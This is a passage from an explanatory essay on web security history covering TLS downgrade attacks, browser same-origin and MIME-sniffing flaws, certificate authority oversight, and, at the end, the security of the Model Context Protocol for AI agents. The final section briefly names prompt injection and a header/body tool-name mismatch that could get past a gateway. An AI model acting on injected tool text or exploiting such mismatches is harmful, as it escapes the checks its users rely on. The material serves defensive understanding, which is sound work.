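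Backward compatibility is the only cause common to all four attacks. In each case, someone could have removed the old feature years earlier with little effect on users. Government export rules are the second most important cause. They were necessary for FREAK and Logjam, since companies would have had no reason to add such weak keys without them, and they contributed to DROWN. Adrian blames the rules for all three attacks and argues that weakening encryption by law does lasting damage. That is fair, but the rules can't explain why the weak methods survived for 15 years after the government relaxed its restrictions. The most common weak prime in Logjam entered the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the change.

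The rivalry between Netscape and Microsoft had little to do with the attacks, none of which used PCT or a difference between PCT and SSL. It may have contributed slightly to POODLE, because changes made partly for show left TLS 1.0 unable to interoperate directly with SSL 3.0 and gave browsers one more version to fall back to. But SSL 2.0 already needed replacing, so Netscape would have had several incompatible versions in circulation even without a competitor.

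Competition between browser makers did more harm much later. Princeton CITP's *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security* argues that browser makers kept SSL 3.0 because the first to drop it would fail on some old sites and lose users to rivals. Even after the POODLE attack, only Firefox had announced definite plans to remove it. The post suggests that the few large makers should have agreed years earlier to switch it off on the same day, which would also work for the email providers in the earlier example.

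There is also a good case that competition in 1995 improved security. PCT repaired real flaws, and its designers had a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in a rival's work. Hallam-Baker thought PCT had fixed a good number of SSL's flaws and SSL 3.0 only a few. A day later, after a Netscape engineer objected, Hallam-Baker explained that the criticism was mostly about the earlier SSL. The criticism therefore supports the claim that PCT improved on SSL 2.0, but is weak evidence that PCT was better than SSL 3.0.

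Netscape had asked for an IETF group two months before Microsoft announced PCT, so the claim that PCT made SSL an open standard needs more qualification. PCT probably weakened Netscape's bargaining position. In July 1995, people at the IETF doubted that Netscape would follow a standard it did not like. A year later, Netscape faced a competitor with its own browser and a published alternative to SSL, and it gave up control of the protocol.

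Giving up control also had a drawback. Fox argued in 2002 that Netscape lost its commercial reason to improve the protocol once the IETF owned it, and that development had stopped in 1996. Fox worked for Microsoft and was arguing for someone else to take the lead, but the dates support the complaint. TLS 1.1 did not come out until 2006, and when the POODLE attack appeared in 2014, 41% of popular secure sites still supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0.

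## How did differences between browsers become security holes?

Netscape and Microsoft settled on one encryption protocol, but their browsers still differed in what they let a page do once it arrived. This is an example of fragmentation, in which incompatible standards, or different implementations of one standard, are used for the same job. Fragmentation created security holes when a browser read a file or cookie differently from how a website's programmers expected. But some flaws were the same in every browser, and the dominance of a single browser created other dangers.

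### The same-origin policy

Suppose someone is logged in to a bank in one browser tab and opens a malicious site in another. Browsers have traditionally attached the bank's login cookie to every request they send to the bank, including requests that the malicious page triggers. If a script on that page could read the replies, it could copy the account details. The same-origin policy prevents this by blocking one site's pages from reading another site's data.

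A "site" here means an origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines as a combination of protocol, host name and port (a number that distinguishes services on the same machine).

| Address | Same origin as http://example.com/? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| http://example.com/path/file | Yes | The path does not count |
| http://example.com:80/ | Yes | 80 is the standard port |
| https://example.com/ | No | Different protocol |
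| http://www.example.com/ | No | Different host |
| http://example.com:8080/ | No, except in older versions of Internet Explorer | Different port |

The policy restricts reading data from other sites much more than sending requests to them. A page can display images from other sites, run scripts it loads from them, and submit forms to them. A browser that blocked all requests between sites could not follow links from one site to another.

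A summary of Barth's standard traces the policy to Netscape Navigator 2.0, the browser that introduced JavaScript in the mid-1990s. Other companies copied it with variations. Internet Explorer, for example, ignored the port, according to Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*. As a result, if different people ran services on the same machine, a page from one service could read pages from the other.

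The IETF did not publish a definition of an origin until December 2011, in Barth's RFC 6454. Barth wrote that the model had "evolved largely organically" and left many details to other specifications. One odd result is that if a university puts every student's pages under one host name, the students share an origin and have no protection from each other. Even in 2017, *Same Origin Policy Security Evaluation* suggested that it might be impossible to find a single formula for all the policy's rules.

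### Two cookie standards that browsers ignored

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website asks the browser to store and send back with later requests. Netscape invented cookies and described them informally on its website. The IETF began writing a formal standard in December 1995 and published it (RFC 2109) in February 1997. By then, websites and browsers already relied on Netscape's version. Under the standard, browsers were also supposed to refuse cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, by default, but the main browser makers did not follow this rule.

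Kristol and Montulli (2000) tried again with RFC 2965, *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, which added message headers called Cookie2 and Set-Cookie2. Browsers largely ignored this version too. Browser makers and websites each had little reason to adopt the headers until the other did.

*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), an IETF standard (RFC 6265), described how software already used cookies. According to Barth, neither Netscape's note nor the two earlier standards had done so. The standard gives websites strict rules for creating cookies. It gives browsers a more lenient, step-by-step procedure so that they can also handle cookies from badly written sites.

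This approach gave browser makers something they could all implement, but it preserved old weaknesses. For example, services on different ports of the same host still share cookies, although the same-origin policy otherwise isolates them from each other.

### When an image is also a web page

A web server labels each file it sends with a type, such as image or HTML. The label matters because a browser only displays an image, but it runs the scripts in an HTML page with all the powers of that page's origin. About 1% of responses had no label, and some servers sent wrong ones, so browsers guessed the type from the content.

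Caballero Bayerri (2010), in *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis*, attributes the spread of guessing to competition. Users preferred a browser that could display a mislabelled page, so once one browser guessed, the others had to follow or risk losing users. There was no specification to copy, and WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, a later standard from a group that browser makers founded, explains that each company had to reverse-engineer its competitors' rules and never fully succeeded.

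Two blog posts, *the hazards of mime sniffing* (2007) and *MSIE facilitates Cross Site Scripting* (2007), describe how an attacker could exploit the differences:

1. The attacker hides HTML containing a script in an image's comment field and uploads the image to a forum.
2. The forum checks that the file is an image and labels it as one whenever someone requests it.
3. The attacker persuades a logged-in member to open the image's address directly.
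4. Firefox displays the picture. Internet Explorer finds HTML in the file, treats it as a page and runs the script.
5. Because the file came from the forum's address, the same-origin policy lets the script read the member's data there and post in the member's name.

An update to Internet Explorer 6 had added a setting to turn off guessing, but Microsoft left guessing on by default in version 7.

In 2009 Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song searched systematically for files like this, using models of the guessing rules in four major browsers. The relevant code in Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1 was secret, so the researchers had to reconstruct those browsers' rules. They ran each browser's guessing code on a sample file and recorded every condition it checked. Then they reversed one condition, calculated a file that would satisfy the new set, and ran the code again. They started from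 seven sample files and spent six hours on each, finding 948 paths through Internet Explorer's code and 1,558 through Safari's.

They also modelled the filters that websites use to check uploads. A program then looked for files that a filter would accept as harmless but a browser would treat as HTML.

| Upload filter | File types that could hide a page from it in Internet Explorer 7 | In Safari 3.1 |
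|---|---|---|
| The Unix "file" tool, whose rules Wikipedia's software used | 6 | 6 |
| HotCRP, a system for managing conference papers | 2 | 0 |

In the HotCRP attack, an author submits a doctored paper, and a reviewer opens it in Internet Explorer. The author's script then runs as if it were part of HotCRP and can give the paper a high score in the reviewer's name.

The attack on Wikipedia exploited a difference in how Wikipedia and Internet Explorer recognised GIFs. Wikipedia accepted files that began with "GIF", while Internet Explorer recognised only "GIF87" and "GIF89". A file that began with "GIF88" passed Wikipedia's check, but Internet Explorer did not recognise it as an image and checked it for HTML instead. Wikipedia also searched uploads for forbidden HTML tags, but its list contained only 8 of the 33 tags it needed. It limited the damage by serving uploads from a separate domain,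 so a malicious script ran in a different origin from the encyclopedia.

*WebBlaze* (Song, 2010) reports seven risky file types across the two browsers and a filter like Wikipedia's, five of which worked in both browsers. The hole was therefore mainly a mismatch between browser and website. Differences between browsers made it harder to close, because a website's filter had to account for several sets of secret rules.

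Guessing could be dangerous even without such differences. Hickson (2014) quotes an exchange in which the security researcher Michal Zalewski wrote that nearly every attempt by browsers to second-guess labels had led to security problems, including attempts that used well-defined rules.

### Conflicting rules inside the same browser

*On the Incoherencies in Web Browser Access Control Policies* (Singh, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2010) looked for contradictions in browsers' rules on what pages could do. The researchers tested Internet Explorer 8, Firefox 3 and 3.5, and Chrome 2, and found that many of the contradictions were between rules in the same browser.

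For example, a website can restrict a cookie to certain paths, such as pages under /accounts. But the same-origin policy ignores paths, so a script elsewhere on the same host can access one of those pages and read the cookie. This defeats the path restriction, even though both rules make sense by themselves.

The browsers also differed in how much they let a page interfere with other sites' windows and frames (areas of a page that display another page):

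| Action by a page from another site | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the whole tab | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Resize the window when several tabs are open | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Redirect a frame inside another site's frame | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The first two are mostly a nuisance, but the third could be expensive. Suppose a malicious page displays a share-trading site in a frame, and the trading site contains a smaller frame with recommendations from an adviser. If the trading site acts on whatever address the small frame shows, the malicious page can redirect that frame and trigger a trade.

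In another of their examples, an attacker who controls one part of a company's website sets a cookie for the whole site. It has the same name as a cookie the company already uses, but its value is "sell" instead of "buy". Internet Explorer 8 replaced the old cookie, while Firefox 3 kept both and sent them together, with nothing to show the server where each came from. Both browsers allowed the attack, but the company's programmers had to handle two different results.

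Singh and colleagues then measured how many websites would be affected if browsers removed the risky features. They loaded the 100,000 most popular sites in a modified copy of Internet Explorer and collected usable data from 89,222.

| Feature | Share of sites using it |
|---|---|
| Redirecting a frame inside another site's frame | 0% |
| Reading cookies through a script's network requests | 0.3% |
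| Any of 12 functions affecting things that belong to the user, such as the clipboard or window size | 0.8% |
| Laying a transparent frame over a frame from another site, which can trick users into clicking hidden buttons | 1.2% |
| Letting a page share access with related hosts by changing its stated domain | 1.9% |
| Setting a cookie's domain from a script | 46% |

The figures are rough because the crawler could not log in to sites, and a site that uses a feature might still work without it. Even so, they suggest that browser makers could have removed several dangerous features with little disruption to websites. Cookies were much harder to fix because so many sites relied on their odd rules. This backward compatibility problem would have existed even with only one browser.

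### Java applets and ActiveX

Browser makers also disagreed about how to run programs downloaded from the web. Sun's Java, which Netscape supported, ran small programs called applets in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep them away from the user's files. An applet could make network connections only to the computer it came from. Microsoft's ActiveX instead ran ordinary Windows programs. A digital signature showed who had published the program, and the user decided whether to trust it.

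*Java Security: From HotJava to Netscape and Beyond* (1996), by Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton, reported serious flaws in Java. One involved the system that translates host names into network addresses. Before an applet connected to a host, Java looked up the host's addresses and checked whether any of them belonged to the applet's home server. An attacker could list two addresses under one name, one for the home server and one for a machine inside the victim's company. The home server's address satisfied the check, and the applet, which was running behind the company's firewall, could then connect to the company's machine. Another flaw let an applet escape the sandbox completely and run any code.

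These were failures to enforce a sensible restriction, and programmers could repair them. ActiveX had a more basic weakness. A signature identifies a program's publisher but does not limit what the program can do. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated this with a signed ActiveX program that shut down the visitor's computer.

Java was better designed than ActiveX for running code from strangers, though its early versions fell short of that design. The rivalry between the two probably did little direct harm, since neither Java's flaws nor ActiveX's weakness depended on the other system, but it made a user's protection depend heavily on which technology a website had chosen.

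### Would a single browser have been safer?

If differences cause holes, a web with only one browser should be safer. The web nearly had only one browser in the early 2000s. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, and within about two years more than 90% of web users had some version of Internet Explorer. Microsoft did not release version 7 until 2006.

Having fewer browsers to plan for made things easier for websites, but it also let attackers reach a huge number of users through one browser's flaws. In June 2004, criminals planted code on legitimate websites that exploited flaws in Internet Explorer to install password-stealing software. The US government's computer emergency team listed switching to another browser as a possible precaution, which was practical only because other browsers still existed.

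Dan Geer and six other security specialists had warned of this danger in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), arguing that in a monoculture, where nearly everyone uses the same software, one flaw can expose nearly everyone at once. They were mainly concerned with Windows, but the same reasoning applies to browsers. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, which is a reason to read it critically but does not refute the argument.

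Suppose, for illustration, that in any month each browser has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that attackers are using, and that these chances are independent.

| | One browser with all the users | Four browsers with a quarter of the users each |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users exposed | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that everyone is exposed at once | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least some users are exposed | 10% | 34% |

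Browser diversity makes a disaster that hits everyone far less likely, but it does not reduce the average risk. It can even raise the risk for a company whose staff use all four browsers, if an attacker needs to get into only one computer. Real browsers also share some code and ideas, so their flaws are not fully independent.

Geer's argument is consistent with the evidence on file types, because his argument concerns browsers' code and that evidence concerns their behaviour. Two browsers can treat a file in exactly the same way with completely different code, and an attack that exploits a programming error in one will then usually fail in the other. Differences in how browsers interpreted the same file, cookie or address were harmful because website programmers could not predict what would happen, but differences in the underlying code were mostly useful. Fragmentation was therefore a cause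 of vulnerability, but a narrower one than the history of competing browsers might suggest.

### Shared specifications and tests

Browser makers could keep their own code and still agree on what it should do. Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the WHATWG (Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group) in 2004, after the web's main standards body, W3C, declined to develop HTML in the direction they wanted. Their work became the basis of HTML5. Earlier HTML standards mostly described correct pages and left browser makers to decide how to handle faulty ones. HTML5 specifies step by step how to process both correct and faulty pages, so different browsers should build the same page from the same broken code. This helps websites that remove scripts from users' posts, because they need to know how a browser will read malformed HTML.

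File-type guessing went through a similar process. *Content-Type Processing Model* (Barth and Hickson, 2009) proposed common rules to the IETF, and the WHATWG later published a standard based on research by Barth, Caballero and Song. The researchers had studied popular browsers' existing rules, a large database of web content and measurements from real users, so that browsers could adopt safer rules without breaking many sites.

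Song describes two principles for guessing file types more safely. A browser should never give a file more power than its label allows, and the opening bytes that identify HTML should never overlap with those that identify other formats. By early 2010 Chrome had adopted the researchers' approach in full. Internet Explorer 8 had adopted only part of it and no longer treated files labelled as images as HTML. Barth (2012) was still urging Microsoft to implement the whole standard.

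A specification helps only if browsers follow it, so browser makers also needed shared tests. Singh and colleagues mention two early efforts: a tool for checking the rules that separate websites, and a community project called Browserscope. The WHATWG's file-type standard now links to web-platform-tests, a large collection of tests that the main browser makers use. A test might send a browser a file with a particular label and check which type the browser chooses. If two browsers disagree, at least one fails, and its developers can find the difference before an attacker does.

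Common specifications helped independent browsers coexist, but maintaining one was still expensive. Opera moved to Google's Chromium code in 2013 and Microsoft's Edge followed in 2020, so a single flaw in Chromium can now affect several of the most widely used browsers.

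## How did browser makers come to enforce rules on certificate authorities?

Browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for websites' identities, to confirm that a page really comes from the site in the address bar. Until 2011, browser makers policed these authorities loosely. They now enforce detailed common rules, mainly by refusing to trust authorities that break them.

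### Certificates, chains and root stores

A certificate links a website's name to its public key, which the browser needs to set up a TLS connection safely. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name, then signs the certificate. Anyone can write a certificate, so its value depends on who signed it.

The browser checks this by following a chain of certificates. When someone visits a shop's website, the site sends its own certificate and an intermediate certificate, which belongs to the authority. The browser checks that the intermediate's key signed the shop's certificate, that a root certificate's key signed the intermediate, and that the root is in its root store, the list of roots it trusts. If any check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning.

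Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each have a root programme, a set of rules for deciding which certificate authorities to trust. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that in practice an authority needs to be accepted by all four, because a public website needs a certificate that every major browser accepts.

A serious weakness of this system is that any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website, so the least secure authority limits the security of every site. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, a thief who tricks or breaks into a careless one can get a false certificate in the bank's name. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 400 organisations held trusted signing certificates in 2013. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a break-in per year, the chance of at least one break-in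 in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

In the early years, certificate authorities largely followed their own policies. They and the browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum in 2005 to agree on common ones. The forum's first standard, from June 2007, covered only "extended validation" certificates, a premium product for which the authority also checks the applicant's legal identity. The standard did not apply to ordinary certificates, although an attacker could do just as much harm with one.

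DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that also issued certificates for government services. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that an independent auditor had checked it every year against an ETSI standard. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed what happened in the summer of 2011:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder gets into DigiNotar's web servers |
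| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the break-in and starts revoking the false certificates it knows about |
| 28 August | Someone publishes a false certificate for Google's sites, which DigiNotar had not revoked |

Attackers had been using that certificate for weeks to impersonate Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never sent the request the count relies on.

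The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, and someone had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar mostly kept on the same machines. Browser makers couldn't block only the false certificates, so they withdrew trust from DigiNotar altogether. That ended its certificate business. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes how it also disrupted the Dutch government services that depended on the company.

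The Forum adopted its Baseline Requirements later in 2011, and they took effect in July 2012. They apply to all publicly trusted website certificates and cover how an authority must verify control of a name, what a certificate must contain, and how to revoke one. The Forum cannot punish an authority that breaks them. Browser makers enforce the requirements through their root programmes, but they need to find out about violations first. The DigiNotar case had shown that they couldn't rely on audits or the authority's own word for that.

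### How a transparency log works

Google's response to attacks of this kind was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. According to Gasser (2018), it doesn't prevent attacks but can drastically reduce the time it takes to detect them. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several logs with different operators.
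2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to include the certificate.
3. The log adds the certificate to a list that can only grow, and regularly signs a fingerprint of the entire list.
4. The website sends the promises to the browser along with its certificate. The browser rejects the certificate if there are too few.
5. Website owners, researchers and browser makers search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

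The fingerprint lets people check a log without downloading it. To make it, the log first computes a short code, called a hash, from each certificate. Any change to the certificate changes its hash completely. The log then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats the process with the results until only one hash is left.

In a log of eight certificates, proving that the third is included takes three hashes: the hash of the fourth certificate, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. A checker who has the third certificate can combine it with these to recompute the top hash and compare the result with the top hash that the log signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion certificates needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the hashes of all the certificates.

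If browsers had required logging in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either publish the false Google certificate in a log or use one that browsers rejected. If it had been logged, Google could have found it within days. Instead, a stranger posted it seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued. Logging gives much less protection to a small company that never checks the logs, unless someone else notices the false certificate.

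*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) explains that browser makers could not require logging everywhere at once because doing so would have broken a large number of websites. Chrome first required it for extended validation certificates, then expanded the requirement to all new certificates in April 2018, about five years after the first version of the standard.

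### What outsiders could now find

Before public logs and large internet scans, outsiders often did not know a certificate or its issuer existed until they came across it. Once the records were public, anyone could test them. Kumar and colleagues turned the Baseline Requirements and a related IETF standard into 220 automatic checks and ran them on 240 million certificates. Their program could check 327,000 certificates per hour on one processor core, so a 32-core machine could check the whole collection in about a day.

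| Year of issue | Certificates | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 0.02% |

Part of this improvement came from a change in who issued certificates. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated authority that started in 2015, had signed 37 million of the certificates valid in July 2017, and only 13 of them had errors. But the number of faulty certificates also fell by 92%, from about 287,000 to 23,000, so the error rate didn't fall only because Let's Encrypt added millions of error-free certificates. Most of the drop in the rate came before 2015, when the Baseline Requirements were new and DigiNotar's fate was recent. Chrome began requiring logging for all certificates later, so that requirement can't explain that drop.

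Small authorities did much worse than the average. Nearly half of the issuing organisations had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and few people discussed the smallest ones in public. The checks were sometimes wrong too, and a correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* withdrew the high error rates the paper had reported for several authorities because the program had misread their certificates.

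Most of the errors were technical, such as a missing field, and did not mean that a thief had obtained a certificate, but they were still a useful warning sign. Among authorities with more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust (a correlation of 0.71, or 0.58 after grouping subsidiaries by parent company). However, the removals in that group involved only two companies, so the correlation is uncertain.

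These measurements end in 2017, and a low error rate is weak evidence about problems the checks can't detect. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had created eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that anyone could work out the private keys and impersonate any website.

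### Removing Symantec and Entrust

Browser makers could remove DigiNotar overnight because it was small, but Symantec's brands accounted for about 5.2 million of the 61 million certificates valid in July 2017, or roughly one in twelve. Removing Symantec at once would have put warnings on a large part of the web.

The case began in January 2017 with a post on a Mozilla mailing list about questionable Symantec certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about those organisations' security problems for some time. Symantec had also had an earlier incident in 2015.

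Google first proposed to start rejecting Symantec's certificates in August 2017. After a public debate, Google moved the main steps to 2018. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome then carried out the plan in stages:

| Chrome version | Certificates from Symantec's old systems that it rejected |
|---|---|
| 65 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66, April 2018 | Those issued before June 2016, which were the riskiest |
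| 70, October 2018 | All the rest, with a few exceptions for independently run authorities |

Websites had more than a year to replace their certificates. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

By 2024 Chrome had a gentler way to stop trusting an authority. On 27 June Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority. The cut-off was postponed briefly to the end of 11 November. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so a website only had to choose a different supplier at its next renewal. Chrome determined a certificate's age from the dates in the log operators' signed promises, which a certificate authority can't change. An authority can put a false date on its own certificate, as the Chinese authority WoSign had done to get around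 an earlier rule.

Google complained of six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve at Entrust, but did not accuse the company of letting an attacker impersonate a website. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) said that the company had misinterpreted the Forum's requirements and that its attempts to fix this had caused further errors unrelated to security. The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move* reports that Mozilla had also pressed Entrust for a plan, and that the company's response failed to persuade its critics.

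This was a harsh penalty for paperwork mistakes, but browser makers had a good reason for it. They can't watch an authority verify its customers, so the way it handles small, visible mistakes is some of the best evidence of how it handles the rest of its work.

Google acted at both speeds in the eMudhra case. Chrome blocked the eight weak keys without waiting for users to update or restart their browsers. In November, the Chrome Root Program announced in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates from the company's remaining root. By then eMudhra had said it was leaving the business, but it had not convinced Google that its other keys were safe.

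### Certificates that last 47 days

Browser makers have also used their position to tighten the rules for everyone. A stolen key is useful until its certificate expires, unless the authority revokes the certificate and browsers detect the revocation. In April 2025 the Forum voted on a proposal by Clint Wilson of Apple to shorten certificates' maximum lifetime in stages (Wilson 2025, *Voting Period Begins*).

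| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

The limit in December 2026 is therefore 200 days. By 2029, authorities will also have to recheck that an applicant controls a domain name if their last check is more than 10 days old, compared with 398 days before the change. Renewing by hand eight times a year is tedious and easy to forget, so most websites will have to automate it.

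*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists 25 of 30 certificate issuers as voting in favour and none against. Taiwan's TWCA, which abstained, called the step from 100 to 47 days "too drastic". It worried that websites that failed to automate might give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

The authorities' support may have been less enthusiastic than it looks. In 2019 they voted down a cut in maximum certificate lifetimes to about 13 months, and Apple imposed it the following year through its own root programme. Authorities that expect a browser maker to impose a cut anyway have good reason to negotiate a slower timetable.

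Google is now making another change on a much shorter timetable. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, says that on 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Affected websites have 102 days to replace their certificates, although neither they nor their authorities broke any rule.

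### Why enforcement worked

The threat to withdraw trust was credible because the browser maker risked little by carrying it out. Unlike dropping SSL 3.0, withdrawing trust was unlikely to drive users to rival browsers, because a website whose authority loses trust can buy a nearly identical certificate from another authority or get one free from Let's Encrypt. If even one major browser rejects an authority's certificates, they become useless to most public sites, so browser makers don't all have to act at the same time.

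Gradual penalties made the threat credible even against large authorities. If Chrome's only option had been to reject all of Symantec's certificates overnight, Symantec could reasonably have expected Google not to do it. The staged plan gave websites time to adapt, and the method used against Entrust did not affect existing certificates.

Public evidence made violations hard to deny and let rival browser makers judge the same facts. Automatic checks took little effort to run, so researchers and volunteers could find many of the violations and browser makers did not need a large staff of inspectors. DigiNotar had yearly audits but no public evidence or automatic checks, and it kept quiet about its break-in for almost six weeks.

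It is hard to say how much each feature contributed, because they developed over the same years and there is no similar web without them to compare against. Automation also reduced errors, and might have done so without any threats. The strongest case is that credible refusal contributed, because without it the Forum's rules would have depended on the goodwill of the companies they bound.

### Who checks the browser makers?

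One objection is that a few browser makers can ruin a certificate authority's business without going through a court or regulator. Google has a particular conflict of interest because it makes the most popular browser and also runs a certificate authority. An authority can argue its case in public, and a company can override Chrome's decision on its own computers, but no independent body hears appeals.

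The EU challenged this arrangement with Article 45 of its revised eIDAS regulation on digital identity. The article requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the identity of the person or company behind a site. National authorities decide which organisations can issue these certificates and supervise them. Supporters wanted users to know who was behind the sites they visited, and accused browser makers of defending a monopoly on setting the rules.

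Opponents of Article 45 feared that browser makers would have to trust authorities they considered unsafe. Last Chance for eIDAS's *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?* argues that a single government could then use one such authority to intercept traffic across the EU, because any trusted authority can vouch for any site. By 8 November 2023, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed a letter against the draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that the article could hold back web security for decades. Dikshit's *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (2025) notes that others dismissed such arguments as disinformation.

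The final text, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity, and nobody may impose extra mandatory requirements on these certificates. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach may take precautions, but it must explain them in writing to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. However, the preamble says that browser makers remain free to secure connections as they think best, despite the duty to recognise these certificates.

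Engineers found a way to reconcile the two by separating identity from encryption. A site can use an ordinary certificate for the connection and attach a qualified one that only states who owns the site. The browser can then show the owner's name without trusting the qualified authority to secure the connection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) allows this arrangement. Mozilla has already built support for it into Firefox (keeler, *extend 1-QWAC API to also be able to verify 2-QWAC certificate chains*).

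The opponents had the better argument about connections. DigiNotar issued qualified certificates (for electronic signatures) and worked for the Dutch state, so official recognition did not guarantee security. A supervisor that has approved an authority may also be slow to admit a mistake, while a browser maker can block a bad key within days. But the EU was right that power over other companies should come with duties, and requiring written reasons and an outside review is a sensible start. The weak point is the end of the process, when the supervisor can ask a browser maker to restore trust in an authority the browser maker considers unsafe. The Commission's detailed rules apply only from 6 January 2027, so it may be some time before a real dispute tests whether a browser maker would comply.

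## Are the protocols for AI agents repeating the early web's mistakes?

The protocols for AI agents are repeating some of the early web's mistakes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common way to connect AI agents to other software, launched in 2024 with no rules for logging in, and thousands of servers still let anyone use them. But competing AI companies adopted it without first releasing their own protocols, and its maintainers have tightened its security several times. The most serious weakness, prompt injection, is in the models rather than the protocol.

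### One protocol for many tools

An agent that plans a business trip may need a calendar, an airline's booking system and an expenses program, each from a different company. Without a shared protocol, someone has to write a connector for every combination of AI application and tool, so ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. If they all use the same protocol, each of the 110 programs needs to support it only once. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for releasing the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

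MCP connects an AI application, called the host, to servers, which are programs that offer tools. A server can run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines. In the current version, from July 2026, a tool call works like this:

1. The host asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The host adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads.
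3. The user asks about otters. The model picks a tool called "search" and fills in the query.
4. The host sends the server a message with the protocol version, the tool's name and the query. If the server requires a login, the message also carries an access token, a code that proves the user gave permission.
5. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the host adds to the model's text.

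The server's operator therefore writes part of what the model reads, both before and after the call.

One detail of the July version shows that its designers learned from older protocols. A message now gives the tool's name in a header as well as in the body, so that a company's gateway can block certain tools without opening the body. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers reject a message if the two names disagree. Otherwise an attacker could put a harmless name in the header to get past the gateway and have the server run a different tool. Attackers once exploited a similar mismatch by uploading files that a website read as images and a browser read as pages.

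### How MCP got its login rules

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) left each client and server to work out how to handle logins. The maintainers then added rules in four steps, all built on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

| Version | Main change to login |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A first framework based on OAuth |
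| June 2025 | A separate authorization server handles logins and issues tokens, and each token works for only one MCP server |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves through a document at a web address |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server sent a reply, and the maintainers deprecate the older, open way of registering clients |

In a typical login, the MCP server refuses the first request and tells the client where to find its authorization server. The client opens a browser window, where the user logs in and approves access. The authorization server sends a one-time code to the client's return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. The token can limit what the client is allowed to do, for example by letting it read files but not change them.

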